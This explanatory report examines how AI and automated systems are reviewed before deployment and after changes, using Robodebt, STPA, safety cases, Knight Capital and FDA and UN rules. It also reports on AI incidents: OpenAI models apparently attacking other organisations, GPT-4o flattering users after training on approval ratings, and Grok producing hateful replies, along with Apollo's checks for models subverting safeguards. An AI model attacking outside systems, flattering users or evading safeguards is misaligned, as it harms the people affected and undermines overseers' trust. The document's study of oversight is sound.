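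A reviewer who knew the benefits system would have had reason to doubt the averaging rule. Peter Whiteford, a social-policy researcher who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, points out in The Conversation that Australian governments had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage part-time and casual work. Averaging assumed steady earnings among people the government had been encouraging to take irregular jobs.

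Lawyers also identified the problem before the launch. The Law Society Journal describes a DHS minute of June 2014 that set out the scheme without identifying the law as an obstacle. The Department of Social Services (DSS) learned of the idea in October and sought legal advice. The advice, given in November, was that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The inquiry found no evidence that anyone passed the advice on to DHS at the time.

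A review with power to stop the scheme would have mattered most between November 2014 and July 2015. The legal advice existed, DHS had not yet sent any debt notices under the scheme, and the government could still have dropped the plan or asked Parliament to change the law. The reviewer would have needed access to both departments' advice, because DHS's own minute did not mention the problem.

After the launch, objections had much less effect. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, a tribunal struck down the use of averaging in many cases, but the scheme continued. It ended only in November 2019, around the time of a Federal Court case that Victoria Legal Aid brought for one recipient, Deanna Amato.

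By then DHS had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to the trade publication Mortgage Business. It had recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reported. In 2020 the government settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero all debts based on averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

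Even a powerful reviewer might have struggled if officials had hidden the advice. In the preface to her report, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, Commissioner Catherine Holmes describes "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal the lack of a legal basis. But if DHS had needed a signed statement of the legal basis before it could start, somebody would have had to produce one or lie.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

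Reviewers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find problems that nobody has raised yet. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed the method, and she and John Thomas describe it in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). STPA begins with the instructions that people and machines give one another, whereas many older methods begin with parts that might break. It does so because an instruction can cause harm even when everything works. The retailer could apply STPA's four steps to the refund agent.

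The first step is to decide what to prevent. The team lists the losses that matter and the hazards, which are the conditions that could lead to them. For the retailer, one loss is money paid to people who are not owed it, and the corresponding hazard is that the agent pays too much on an order. Another loss is an honest customer going without a refund, and the hazard is that a valid claim remains unpaid.

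**Step 2: draw who controls what.** Managers write the agent's instructions and set the $200 limit. The agent orders payments, the payment software makes them, and employees approve larger sums. The team also draws the feedback each receives. The payment software reports to the agent whether a payment went through, and managers see the monthly total paid.

In **step 3**, the team looks for unsafe actions by considering four ways each instruction could cause a hazard. This table covers the agent's instruction to pay a refund.

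| How the instruction could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| **The agent does not give it** | The agent refuses a valid claim because the customer cannot take a photograph |
| **The agent gives it** | The agent pays a third refund of $200 on the same order |
| **The timing or order is wrong** | The agent pays before it has checked for earlier refunds |
| **It stops too soon or lasts too long** | The agent keeps refunding a monthly charge after the service is working again |

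**Step 4 is to work out how each unsafe action could happen.** The agent might pay a third refund because it has access only to the current conversation and has no record of the first two. Less obviously, a customer could open two conversations at once. Two copies of the agent would then check the order at the same moment, find no earlier refund, and each pay $200. This can happen without any part failing, and a simulation that runs one conversation at a time would not reveal it.

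The agent might refuse a valid claim because its instructions require a photograph. Managers would probably not notice, since they see the claims it pays but not the ones it wrongly refuses.

From these two unsafe actions, the team can derive two constraints:

- The payment software must add up all refunds on an order, handle them one at a time, and reject any that would take the total above $200 without an employee's approval.
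- The agent must pass a claim to an employee if the only reason to refuse it is a missing photograph.

Simulation is useful again now that testers know to open several conversations at once. STPA does not estimate how often any of this will happen. It also covers only what the team drew in the diagram. If the agent can send gift cards and the team left that out, nobody will consider what happens when it sends too many.

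### Peer review in Canada

Peer review relies on people from outside the project to notice what its team left out. Canada requires it for federal decision systems above the lowest impact level, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat published a guide to it on 6 January 2025.

A reviewer should have at least five years' relevant experience, though the department may accept a combination of education and experience instead. Relevant fields include technical ones such as statistics and ethical ones such as privacy. Reviewers can come from government, universities, civil-society groups or private firms. The Secretariat recommends choosing them from outside the department, and warns that two departments that review each other's systems may not appear impartial.

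The department should give the reviewer:

- a description of what the system does, its limits, and where people step in
- the source code, design documents and information about the model
- details of the data and any problems with its quality
- the results of tests for bias, and what affected people said when consulted
- privacy and security assessments
- the legal authority for the system and a record of who approved it

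The review may take one to three months. It should begin when the system is nearly finished but the department still has time to fix what the reviewer finds. Under the Secretariat's guide, reviewers assess the supporting documents but do not have to reproduce the results, so a reviewer could accept a test report that contains a mistake.

The final report separates major issues, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones. The department must respond, either by committing to changes or by explaining why it rejects a recommendation. The responsible assistant deputy minister then considers the report and the response. If the department publishes only a summary before launch, it must justify withholding the full report. The guide encourages the department to publish its response but does not require it.

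A Canadian-style review might have stopped Robodebt, because the reviewer would probably have asked what legal authority the scheme had. But the reviewer would have worked mainly from DHS's papers, and the unfavourable legal advice was at DSS. To be reasonably sure of finding it, the reviewer would have had to ask every department involved whether it had obtained legal advice. The guide also doesn't list law among its examples of relevant expertise, although Canada's directive separately requires departments to consult their own lawyers.

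### Safety cases

Canadian reviewers have to work out from a pile of documents whether a system is acceptable. With a safety case, the developer has to argue explicitly that it is. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

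The retailer might write this one after adding the new check on totals:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | Without an employee's approval, nobody can get more than $200 from the agent on one order |
| **Argument** | The payment software adds up the refunds on each order and blocks any that would take the total above $200 |
| **Evidence** | An outside engineer read the code; 10,000 simulated attempts to exceed the limit failed, as did 20 on the live system |
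| **Doubt** | The agent can also send gift cards, through a separate program that does not check the total |

If the doubt is justified, the claim is false even though all the evidence is accurate. The argument relied on an unstated assumption that money could leave only through the payment software. The retailer could apply the same check to gift cards or remove the agent's ability to issue them. It could also narrow the claim to cash refunds, but a reviewer should then ask who is responsible for the gift cards.

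Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013), in *Eliminative Induction*, recommend building confidence in a claim by ruling out reasons to doubt it. A doubt can be about the claim itself (for example, a customer has already received $600), the evidence (the 10,000 attempts used an old version of the software), or the step from evidence to claim, as with the gift cards. More testing rarely resolves the last kind of doubt, since the tests may all be correct and still not support the conclusion.

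*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives an example in which automated cars have 10% fewer deaths than ordinary cars, but only because they all have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. Suppose that over the same distance, ordinary cars have 100 deaths, the new cars have 90 when the computer drives, and the new cars would have 80 with people driving. The automated cars are then 10% safer than the average car, but letting the computer drive causes 12.5% more deaths than having people drive the same cars.

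Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis by Goodall which estimated that early users of one driver-assistance feature had 11% more crashes with the feature on than off, so the subsidy may not be purely hypothetical. A reviewer can spot the flaw by asking what the new cars are compared with. Simulating the automated cars more precisely would not correct the comparison.

### How much do reviewers find?

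The best measurements come from software inspections. In the form that Michael Fagan introduced at IBM, the members of a small team prepare separately and then go through a design or program together. A moderator leads the meeting, someone records the errors, and the moderator later checks that the author has corrected them.

*Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development* (Fagan, 1976) reports on a program of about 4,400 lines at an insurance company. Inspections found 82% of the errors discovered by the end of six months' use, and testing found the rest. That is impressive, but the figure comes from a single program by two programmers and leaves out any errors that nobody had discovered by then.

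Results are less favourable in experiments where researchers know the errors beforehand. In *A Controlled Experiment in Program Testing and Code Walkthroughs/Inspections* (1978), Glenford Myers gave 59 experienced professionals a small program with 15 known errors. Some tested the program by running it, and others reviewed it in teams. On average they found about five errors, and no method was significantly better than the others. But different people found different errors. Pairs who tested the program independently and then pooled their results did best, though this fell well short of doubling the number of errors found.

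In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1987) had 32 professionals and 42 advanced students look for faults in small programs. The professionals found more faults by reading the code than by running tests. Reading was better for finding mistakes in how parts of a program connect, while testing against the specification was better for finding mistakes in which steps the program takes. Students did not gain a consistent advantage from reading, so the benefit may depend on experience.

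These studies are about code, but reviewing prose rules is more like reviewing the written requirements in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (1995). Porter, Votta and Basili had 48 graduate students search these requirements for faults. Some used a general checklist, and others received specific questions that differed for each member of a team. Teams with specific questions found about 35% more faults. The checklist was no better than reading without any method. Meetings did not help overall, because teams forgot or dropped about as many faults as they discovered. Some later replications did not reproduce the advantage of specific questions.

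There is much less evidence about methods such as STPA. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with two older methods by having 21 students analyse a train door, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. In fault tree analysis, the team works backwards from an accident to combinations of failures that could cause it. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team considers what would happen if each part failed. Students using STPA identified more of the software's safety requirements, but they needed more time.

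The older methods are most likely to miss harm that occurs without a failure, such as two copies of the refund agent each paying $200. Leveson reports one comparison in which the Electric Power Research Institute had experts analyse a nuclear plant design with several methods. Only the STPA team found the cause of a real accident that the organisers had not told the analysts about. This is a single case, and Leveson invented STPA.

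In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods* (2019), however, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied both methods to the same collision-avoidance system for cars and got similar results.

Researchers usually have no complete list of a real system's hazards, so they can count what one method found and another missed, but not what every method missed. The evidence justifies having two people examine an important rule separately, with different questions, but it doesn't support a claim that a reviewed rule has had, say, 90% of its faults removed.

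### Looking for reassurance

In September 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, should have identified the danger.

*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and that the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems, the contractor, left about 40% of the hazards open when it handed over its reports. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, indicated that it was satisfied without having read the reports.

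Leveson criticises safety cases more generally in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is, and to explain away the rest. A safety case written at the end of a project is particularly vulnerable to this bias, because by then the company has spent the money and wants to launch. She thinks engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis.

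Defenders reply that this is an argument for changing who reads the case and what they look for. Reviewers should search for evidence that would defeat each claim, and the authors should have to answer it. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 out of 1,000 systems have a serious fault. If reviewers look mostly for support, they might refuse only five of the faulty systems and approve all 900 sound ones. About 9.5% of the approved systems would then be faulty, compared with 10% if there were no review.

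Now suppose that reviewers search for reasons to refuse. They find the fault in 60 of the 100 faulty systems, but also wrongly hold up 90 of the sound ones. They approve 850 systems, of which 40, or 4.7%, are faulty, so the risk roughly halves. Whether that justifies the delays depends on how much harm a fault could do, which is a good reason to reserve such reviews for high-risk rules.

The reply is convincing in principle, but it does not fully answer Leveson's objection. Reviewers usually see the developer's argument first, and may question only the subjects it covers. A reviewer of the retailer's case could spend a week trying to break the payment software and never ask about gift cards. It is probably better for at least one person to list the hazards before reading the case. The Nimrod safety case also had a formally independent reviewer, so independence alone does not guarantee a search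 for problems.

### What reviewers need in order to stop a bad rule

Without authority, even a well-equipped reviewer can only complain. The people who saw the legal problem with Robodebt worked for a department that was not building the system. Canadian peer reviewers have access to far more evidence, but a department can proceed against their advice if it explains why. QinetiQ had a formal role in the Nimrod safety case and could have objected, but it did not read the reports.

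Some practical arrangements could help. The project team should not choose the reviewer alone or be able to end the contract because of an unwelcome finding. The reviewer should be able to request documents the team did not offer, repeat a sample of its tests, and speak to staff without a manager present. Someone outside the project should have to approve the launch in writing and receive the reviewer's objections unedited.

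A reviewer with a veto may use it too often if they are blamed for every accident but get no credit for a useful product. One solution is to let someone more senior overrule the reviewer, but only if they publish their reasons. In the case of Robodebt, a minister would then have had to explain publicly why the government was going ahead with a rule that its own lawyers considered unlawful.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

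Reviews usually take place before deployment, but training an AI model can itself cause harm if the model escapes its test environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper, argued that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. On 28 September 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed something similar for its own training.

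OpenAI writes in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it should require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, the process would work as follows:

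1. The training team writes a case that covers how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model, and how it monitors it.
2. Another employee writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team must respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or vice-president of research responsible, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
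4. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm in time. If a new problem undermines the case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI starts a plan to pause all the affected runs.

The dissent report directly addresses the worry about confirmation. The veto is stronger than anything in Canada's peer review. Auditors would have enough access to check the case, and the leader responsible for the run would be accountable for it in performance reviews.

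In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the plan as far better than current practice, if OpenAI fully implements it. He would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that one level of management does not hold them all. He wants an attempt at misconduct to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. He is uneasy about relying on a list of risks, and doubts that even the full set of measures would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

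His point about management has some support from OpenAI's recent history. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that two employees e-mailed top executives months before the company's models attacked other organisations. They warned that OpenAI was not monitoring new models properly during testing, and the executives ignored them. The warning had reached people with the power to act, so executives might have ignored a dissent report too. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, blames the company's culture more than any missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

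The person who writes the dissent would also be an OpenAI employee. In October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers, who warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly. OpenAI denies dismissing them for raising concerns, and in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* it says they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, but a potential dissenter may be cautious either way.

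OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage. On 16 November it had signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for subverting safeguards and whether anyone would notice such an attempt.

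The assessors will see unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, but they will have less access than an employee. Mowshowitz objects that they cannot use OpenAI's internal chat and that the company limits whom they may speak to. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The three dismissed researchers argue that this arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to.

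OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and it plans to list the questions it could not assess.

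## How much checking does a changed rule need?

Every review examines one version of a rule set, and companies keep changing their rules. The size of an edit is a poor guide to how much checking it needs. Suppose the retailer raises the refund agent's limit from $200 to $2,000. The edit adds a single zero, but the retailer can now lose ten times as much on one refund, and the most the agent could pay out in a month rises from $10 million to $100 million. Rewriting all the retailer's greetings would change hundreds of words but carry very little risk.

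Knight Capital, OpenAI and xAI have each made a rule change that went badly wrong. In each case, a check lasting a few hours at most might have caught the fault.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router, the program that sends customers' orders to the exchanges, ran out of control for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the settlement order from the US securities regulator, the fault had built up over nine years:

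1. The router split each customer's order into smaller ones. In an old mode called Power Peg, a counter stopped it once the customer's order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to a different part of the program. It did not test whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on.
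4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one.

When the programme opened, the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, so Power Peg started there too. The faulty code turned 212 small orders into more than four million trades.

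Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The account in which the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it, and the monitoring screen did not display the limits.

The quickest check, having a second technician compare the code on the eight servers, would have taken minutes. The SEC found that a written procedure requiring this could have prevented the event. Knight also had a warning that day, when its systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled" in the 90 minutes before the market opened. Nobody acted on them. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

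### OpenAI's withdrawn update, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One change rewarded the model during training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

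The automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The Model Spec discourages sycophancy, but OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company had to choose between the users' reactions and the experts' unease, and it released the update.

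The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured users' approval, and the update had trained the model partly on that approval. A model that had learned to please people too much would probably do well on the test.

A better check would have been to write 200 messages in which somebody describes a reckless plan or states something false, give them to the old and new versions, and have two people compare the answers. This might have taken an afternoon and would probably have revealed the change. It might not have stopped the release, since OpenAI had already overruled the experts who were uneasy.

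By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It edited the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI then changed its release process so that problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality can block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some releases early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It now promises to announce even subtle changes and list their known limitations.

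### Grok, May and July 2025

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. Like other chatbots, it receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company can edit without retraining the model. Such an edit can quickly change how a model behaves, as the programmer Lucas Hansen told Fortune (2025).

Early on 14 May 2025, an xAI employee added an instruction about a political topic to Grok's prompt. Newsday (2025) reported that Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or video games. xAI already had a review process for such edits, but the company said the change had bypassed it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). In February, xAI had blamed another employee for changing the prompt without asking anyone.

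xAI promised to publish its system prompts so that the public could comment on every change, and to prevent employees from editing them without review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that it was also setting up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The most useful cheap check would have been software that rejects any edit until a second person approves it. Twenty questions on unrelated subjects would probably have exposed the fault as well, because it appeared in so many conversations.

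In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation. According to the company, a change to other software that feeds into Grok restored a set of retired instructions on the night of 7 July, much as Knight's flag had brought back Power Peg. The change was live for 16 hours. xAI tested the instructions in different combinations and blamed three of them. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep it engaging. When the post was hateful, Grok tended to match it.

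Publishing the prompts had not helped. The independent AI researcher Simon Willison points out in *14 posts tagged “grok”* that the prompts xAI had published did not include the line about political correctness. Other software added it later, so reviewers of the published text could not have found it. xAI could have recorded the complete text that reached the model and had a program compare it with the approved version in seconds.

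The retired instructions may not have been the whole cause. PolitiFact reports that xAI had also edited the published prompt shortly before, telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Willison first suspected these lines. He also quotes the objection that other companies' models would not start praising Hitler after a small prompt edit, so xAI's model may already have had weaker safeguards. The New York Times put the same questions to Grok as its prompt changed, and according to The Decoder, Grok's answers to more than half of them had moved to the political right by 11 July.

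### How to check a change

The retailer can begin with a change-impact analysis, working out what a change could affect before deciding what to test. It lists every place where the $200 limit matters, including the agent's instructions, the payment software and the check on each order's total. The limit also affects a fraud report that flags any customer who receives more than $1,000 in a month. Under the old limit, the agent had to pay a customer at least six times to trigger the report. Now a single refund can trigger it, so the report may fill up with honest customers. Finally, the retailer asks who might behave differently. A false claim for $2,000 justifies more effort than one for $200, so it will probably attract more skilful fraudsters.

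Programmers have tools that find every line of ordinary code that uses a particular value. No equivalent exists for a language model's prompt, because any sentence in it can influence any answer. An impact analysis can still show what damage the model could do with its tools, but you need broad testing to find out how a new prompt affects its behaviour.

The next step is regression testing, which means rerunning the old tests. The retailer keeps all its earlier tests, including one for each error it has fixed, and investigates every result that changes. Some results should change, since the agent may now pay a $500 claim that used to need approval. The old tests never let the agent approve a claim between $200 and $2,000 itself, so the retailer must write new ones, including claims for $1,999, $2,000 and $2,001.

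A language model's output also varies from run to run. If the agent has a 98% chance of passing each of 200 tests, it will fail about four of them each time the full set is run, even if nothing has changed. So the retailer should run each test several times before and after the change and compare the pass rates.

The retailer can also run the old and new versions on the same cases without letting the new one pay anyone. This uses past requests, like OpenAI's replay of conversations, but reviewers need to read only the cases in which the two versions disagree. Suppose the agent used to pass 1,000 claims a month for between $200 and $2,000 to employees. The retailer gives last month's claims to the agent under the new limit and compares its decisions with theirs:

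- The agent pays 30 claims that employees refused. On a second look, 24 of them are false, and they average $900 each, so the new limit would lose $21,600 a month.
- If an employee spends six minutes on each claim and costs $30 an hour, the new limit would save $3,000 a month.

The retailer has learned that the change is a bad idea before losing any money. It could repeat the calculation with a limit of $300 or $400. The comparison would not reveal false claims that both the agent and the employees accepted.

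If a change passes these tests, the retailer can release it to a small share of customers first. It should choose them at random, decide beforehand which results would end the trial, and make sure it can return to the old version. The share must be large enough to include enough of the cases that matter. A trial with 1% of customers would cover about 500 requests a month, but only about ten would be for $200 to $2,000. If the agent wrongly pays 2.4% of such requests, as in the comparison above, a month of the trial has about a one in five chance of showing any wrong payments.

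Knight had also installed its new code in stages, starting on 27 July, but the exchange's programme did not open until 1 August. The staged installation therefore could not show how the servers would handle the new orders.

Knight's experience also shows why a company should practise returning to the old version. The old code was harmless only while no orders arrived with the reused flag. The retailer should restore the old version in a test system, send it the kinds of request the new version receives, and measure how long this takes. Restoring the old limit will not recover refunds the agent has already paid.

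### Approving changes in advance

Manufacturers of medical devices in the United States normally need new permission from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety. That would be slow for AI software that its maker wants to retrain regularly, so the FDA also lets manufacturers describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan, which it approves together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for devices that use AI.

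FDA officials explained the three parts of a plan in a webinar on the previous version, *Final Guidance* (2025). The first part lists each change and the performance the device must reach afterwards. The second sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

When the manufacturer wants to make a change, it first checks whether the plan lists that change, then whether it has followed the agreed methods and met the agreed performance. If so, it may introduce the change and keep a record of it. Otherwise, it must work out whether it needs a new application, and in most cases it will.

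The retailer could write a similar plan for its refund agent:

| Planned change | Required test | When the change needs a full review |
|---|---|---|
| **A limit between $150 and $250** | Old and new limits on last month's claims, and payments just above and below the new limit | Expected losses from false claims exceed $10,000 a month |
| **New wording about photographs** | 5,000 simulated damage claims, honest and false | The agent pays more false claims or refuses more honest ones than before |
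| **A newer language model** | All earlier tests, plus hostile messages | The agent attempts a payment above the limit, even if the software blocks it |

A limit of $2,000 is not in the plan, so it needs a full review.

With such a plan, the manufacturer has to choose the pass mark before it sees the result, when it has less reason to choose a convenient one. But it may be tempted to list every change it can think of. In a 2024 draft for all medical devices, quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the FDA asked that a plan list only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A plan is also optional, and it cannot cover changes that nobody expected.

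Canada's requirement to reassess government software after a significant modification covers unexpected changes. Under the Government of Canada guide, upgrading a system's analytical capabilities or using it for another service counts as significant. Security patches, regular maintenance and moving a system unchanged to a different host do not, nor does retraining a model unless it significantly affects how the model functions.

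The department often cannot know whether retraining has had such an effect until it tests the new model, and the guide does not specify a test or a pass mark. An FDA plan would require both. The exemption for moving a system unchanged also depends on the move going as intended. Knight's technician was only supposed to install the same code on eight servers. Departments could keep the exemption but require someone to confirm afterwards that every server runs the approved version.

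### When small changes add up

Suppose the retailer requires a full review only if a change raises the limit by more than 10%. Managers then raise it by 10% every month. After two years the limit is about $1,970, and nobody has reviewed it.

The same can happen with errors. Suppose the agent makes 100 mistakes in a test of 10,000 requests, and each update increases its error rate by 5%. The next version will make about 105 mistakes, but chance can easily produce a difference of ten or more, so the update passes. After 20 updates, the agent makes about 265 mistakes. If the retailer compared each version with the original instead of the previous one, the increase would probably stand out after about six updates.

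The FDA has a rule against one form of this drift. A manufacturer can apply for permission to sell a device by showing that it is equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the older one as the FDA authorised it, without any changes later made under the plan.

Changes that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. Leaving Power Peg on the servers, moving its counter and reusing its flag caused no losses until all three combined with the missed server. Ten changes can form 45 pairs, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. A company should at least test the final combination. OpenAI did so with GPT-4o but missed the resulting sycophancy because it had no test for it.

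The retailer therefore needs a trigger for full review that compares the current rules with the last version to receive one. It could require a new review when any of these conditions is met:

- The largest possible loss from a single action has doubled, or a mistake has become harder to undo.
- The agent has gained a new tool, a new group of customers or a new source of instructions.
- The current and last fully reviewed versions disagree on more than 2% of a fixed set of 5,000 cases, or on any case that reviewers have marked as critical.
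- The retailer has made 20 changes, or a year has passed, since the last full review.

The rise to $2,000 would trigger a review immediately, and the monthly rises of 10% would do so in the eighth month. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement. If reviews keep finding serious faults, the retailer should hold them more often. It should also hide some of the 5,000 cases from the people who write the changes, who may otherwise improve the agent only on the cases they have seen.

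Emergencies need an exception. OpenAI's edit on the Sunday night reduced the harm while the company prepared to restore the old model, and a full review would have delayed the edit. But Knight's staff also acted quickly and made the losses worse. In an emergency, switching a function off is usually safer than rewriting it. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the unwanted orders, but Knight had no guidance on when staff should do that. The retailer could decide now that if losses pass a set amount in a day, the agent stops paying and employees handle every claim. Any rule edited in a hurry should go through the normal checks within a few days.

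## What do laws and company policies require before deployment?

The retailer can choose its own trigger for a full review because hardly any law specifies how an online shop must test a refund agent. Makers of driverless cars have much less freedom. Companies that build the most capable AI models are in between, with some legal duties and a larger number of voluntary promises.

| Regime | What triggers deeper checking | Main evidence | Who checks it | Outside approval before release? |
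|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UN Regulation on automated driving** | The system does all the driving | Safety management, safety case, tests | One country's approval authority | Yes |
| **US federal vehicle law** | A suspected defect or breach | The manufacturer's own certificate | The regulator, after sale | No |
| **EU AI Act, high-risk systems** | The use, such as hiring or credit | Risk management, tests, technical file | Usually the provider itself | Usually not |
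| **EU AI Act, largest general models** | Computing power used in training | Model evaluations, including hostile tests | The provider; the EU's AI Office can investigate | No |
| **California's SB 53** | Computing power and company revenue | A published safety framework and release report | The company; the state can sue | No |
| **OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies** | Dangerous abilities | Tests of abilities and safeguards | Mostly the company | No |

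### The UN regulations on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for vehicles that can do all the driving themselves. It voted twice on identical rules because two treaties govern this area, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States, Canada and China. The matching UN Regulation falls under a 1958 treaty whose members include the EU and Japan. Under the 1958 treaty, a manufacturer that gains approval in one member country can sell the vehicle in the others without further checks.

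The UN Regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's 62 members (at least 13) object. This seems unlikely because the members that voted in June were unanimous, so the rules should take effect at the end of January 2027.

The Global Technical Regulation is a template. Under the procedure in NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country decides through its own process whether to adopt all or part of it, and a country that cannot do so must explain why in writing. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) describes the current American system, in which manufacturers certify their own vehicles without government approval before sale, and NHTSA tests vehicles and investigates defects afterwards.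 A safety case that a carmaker must get approved before selling a driverless car in Germany may therefore remain voluntary in Texas.

Both UN texts require the same things of a manufacturer. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* and Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe the main ones:

- a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and reducing risks from design until the vehicle goes out of service, which auditors examine
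- a safety case arguing that the vehicle is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- simulators, tracks and other test environments that meet criteria for credibility
- monitoring of the vehicles in use, with reports of serious events to the authorities
- a recorder in each vehicle that stores safety-related data

Auditing the company partly makes up for what tests cannot show. An authority cannot wait for a fleet to drive 275 million miles without a death, but it can ask how a report of a car passing a school bus reaches the engineers, and who can take the fleet off the road. Finding good procedures does not prove that the cars are safe, but if the procedures are bad, the authority has reason to doubt the rest of the evidence.

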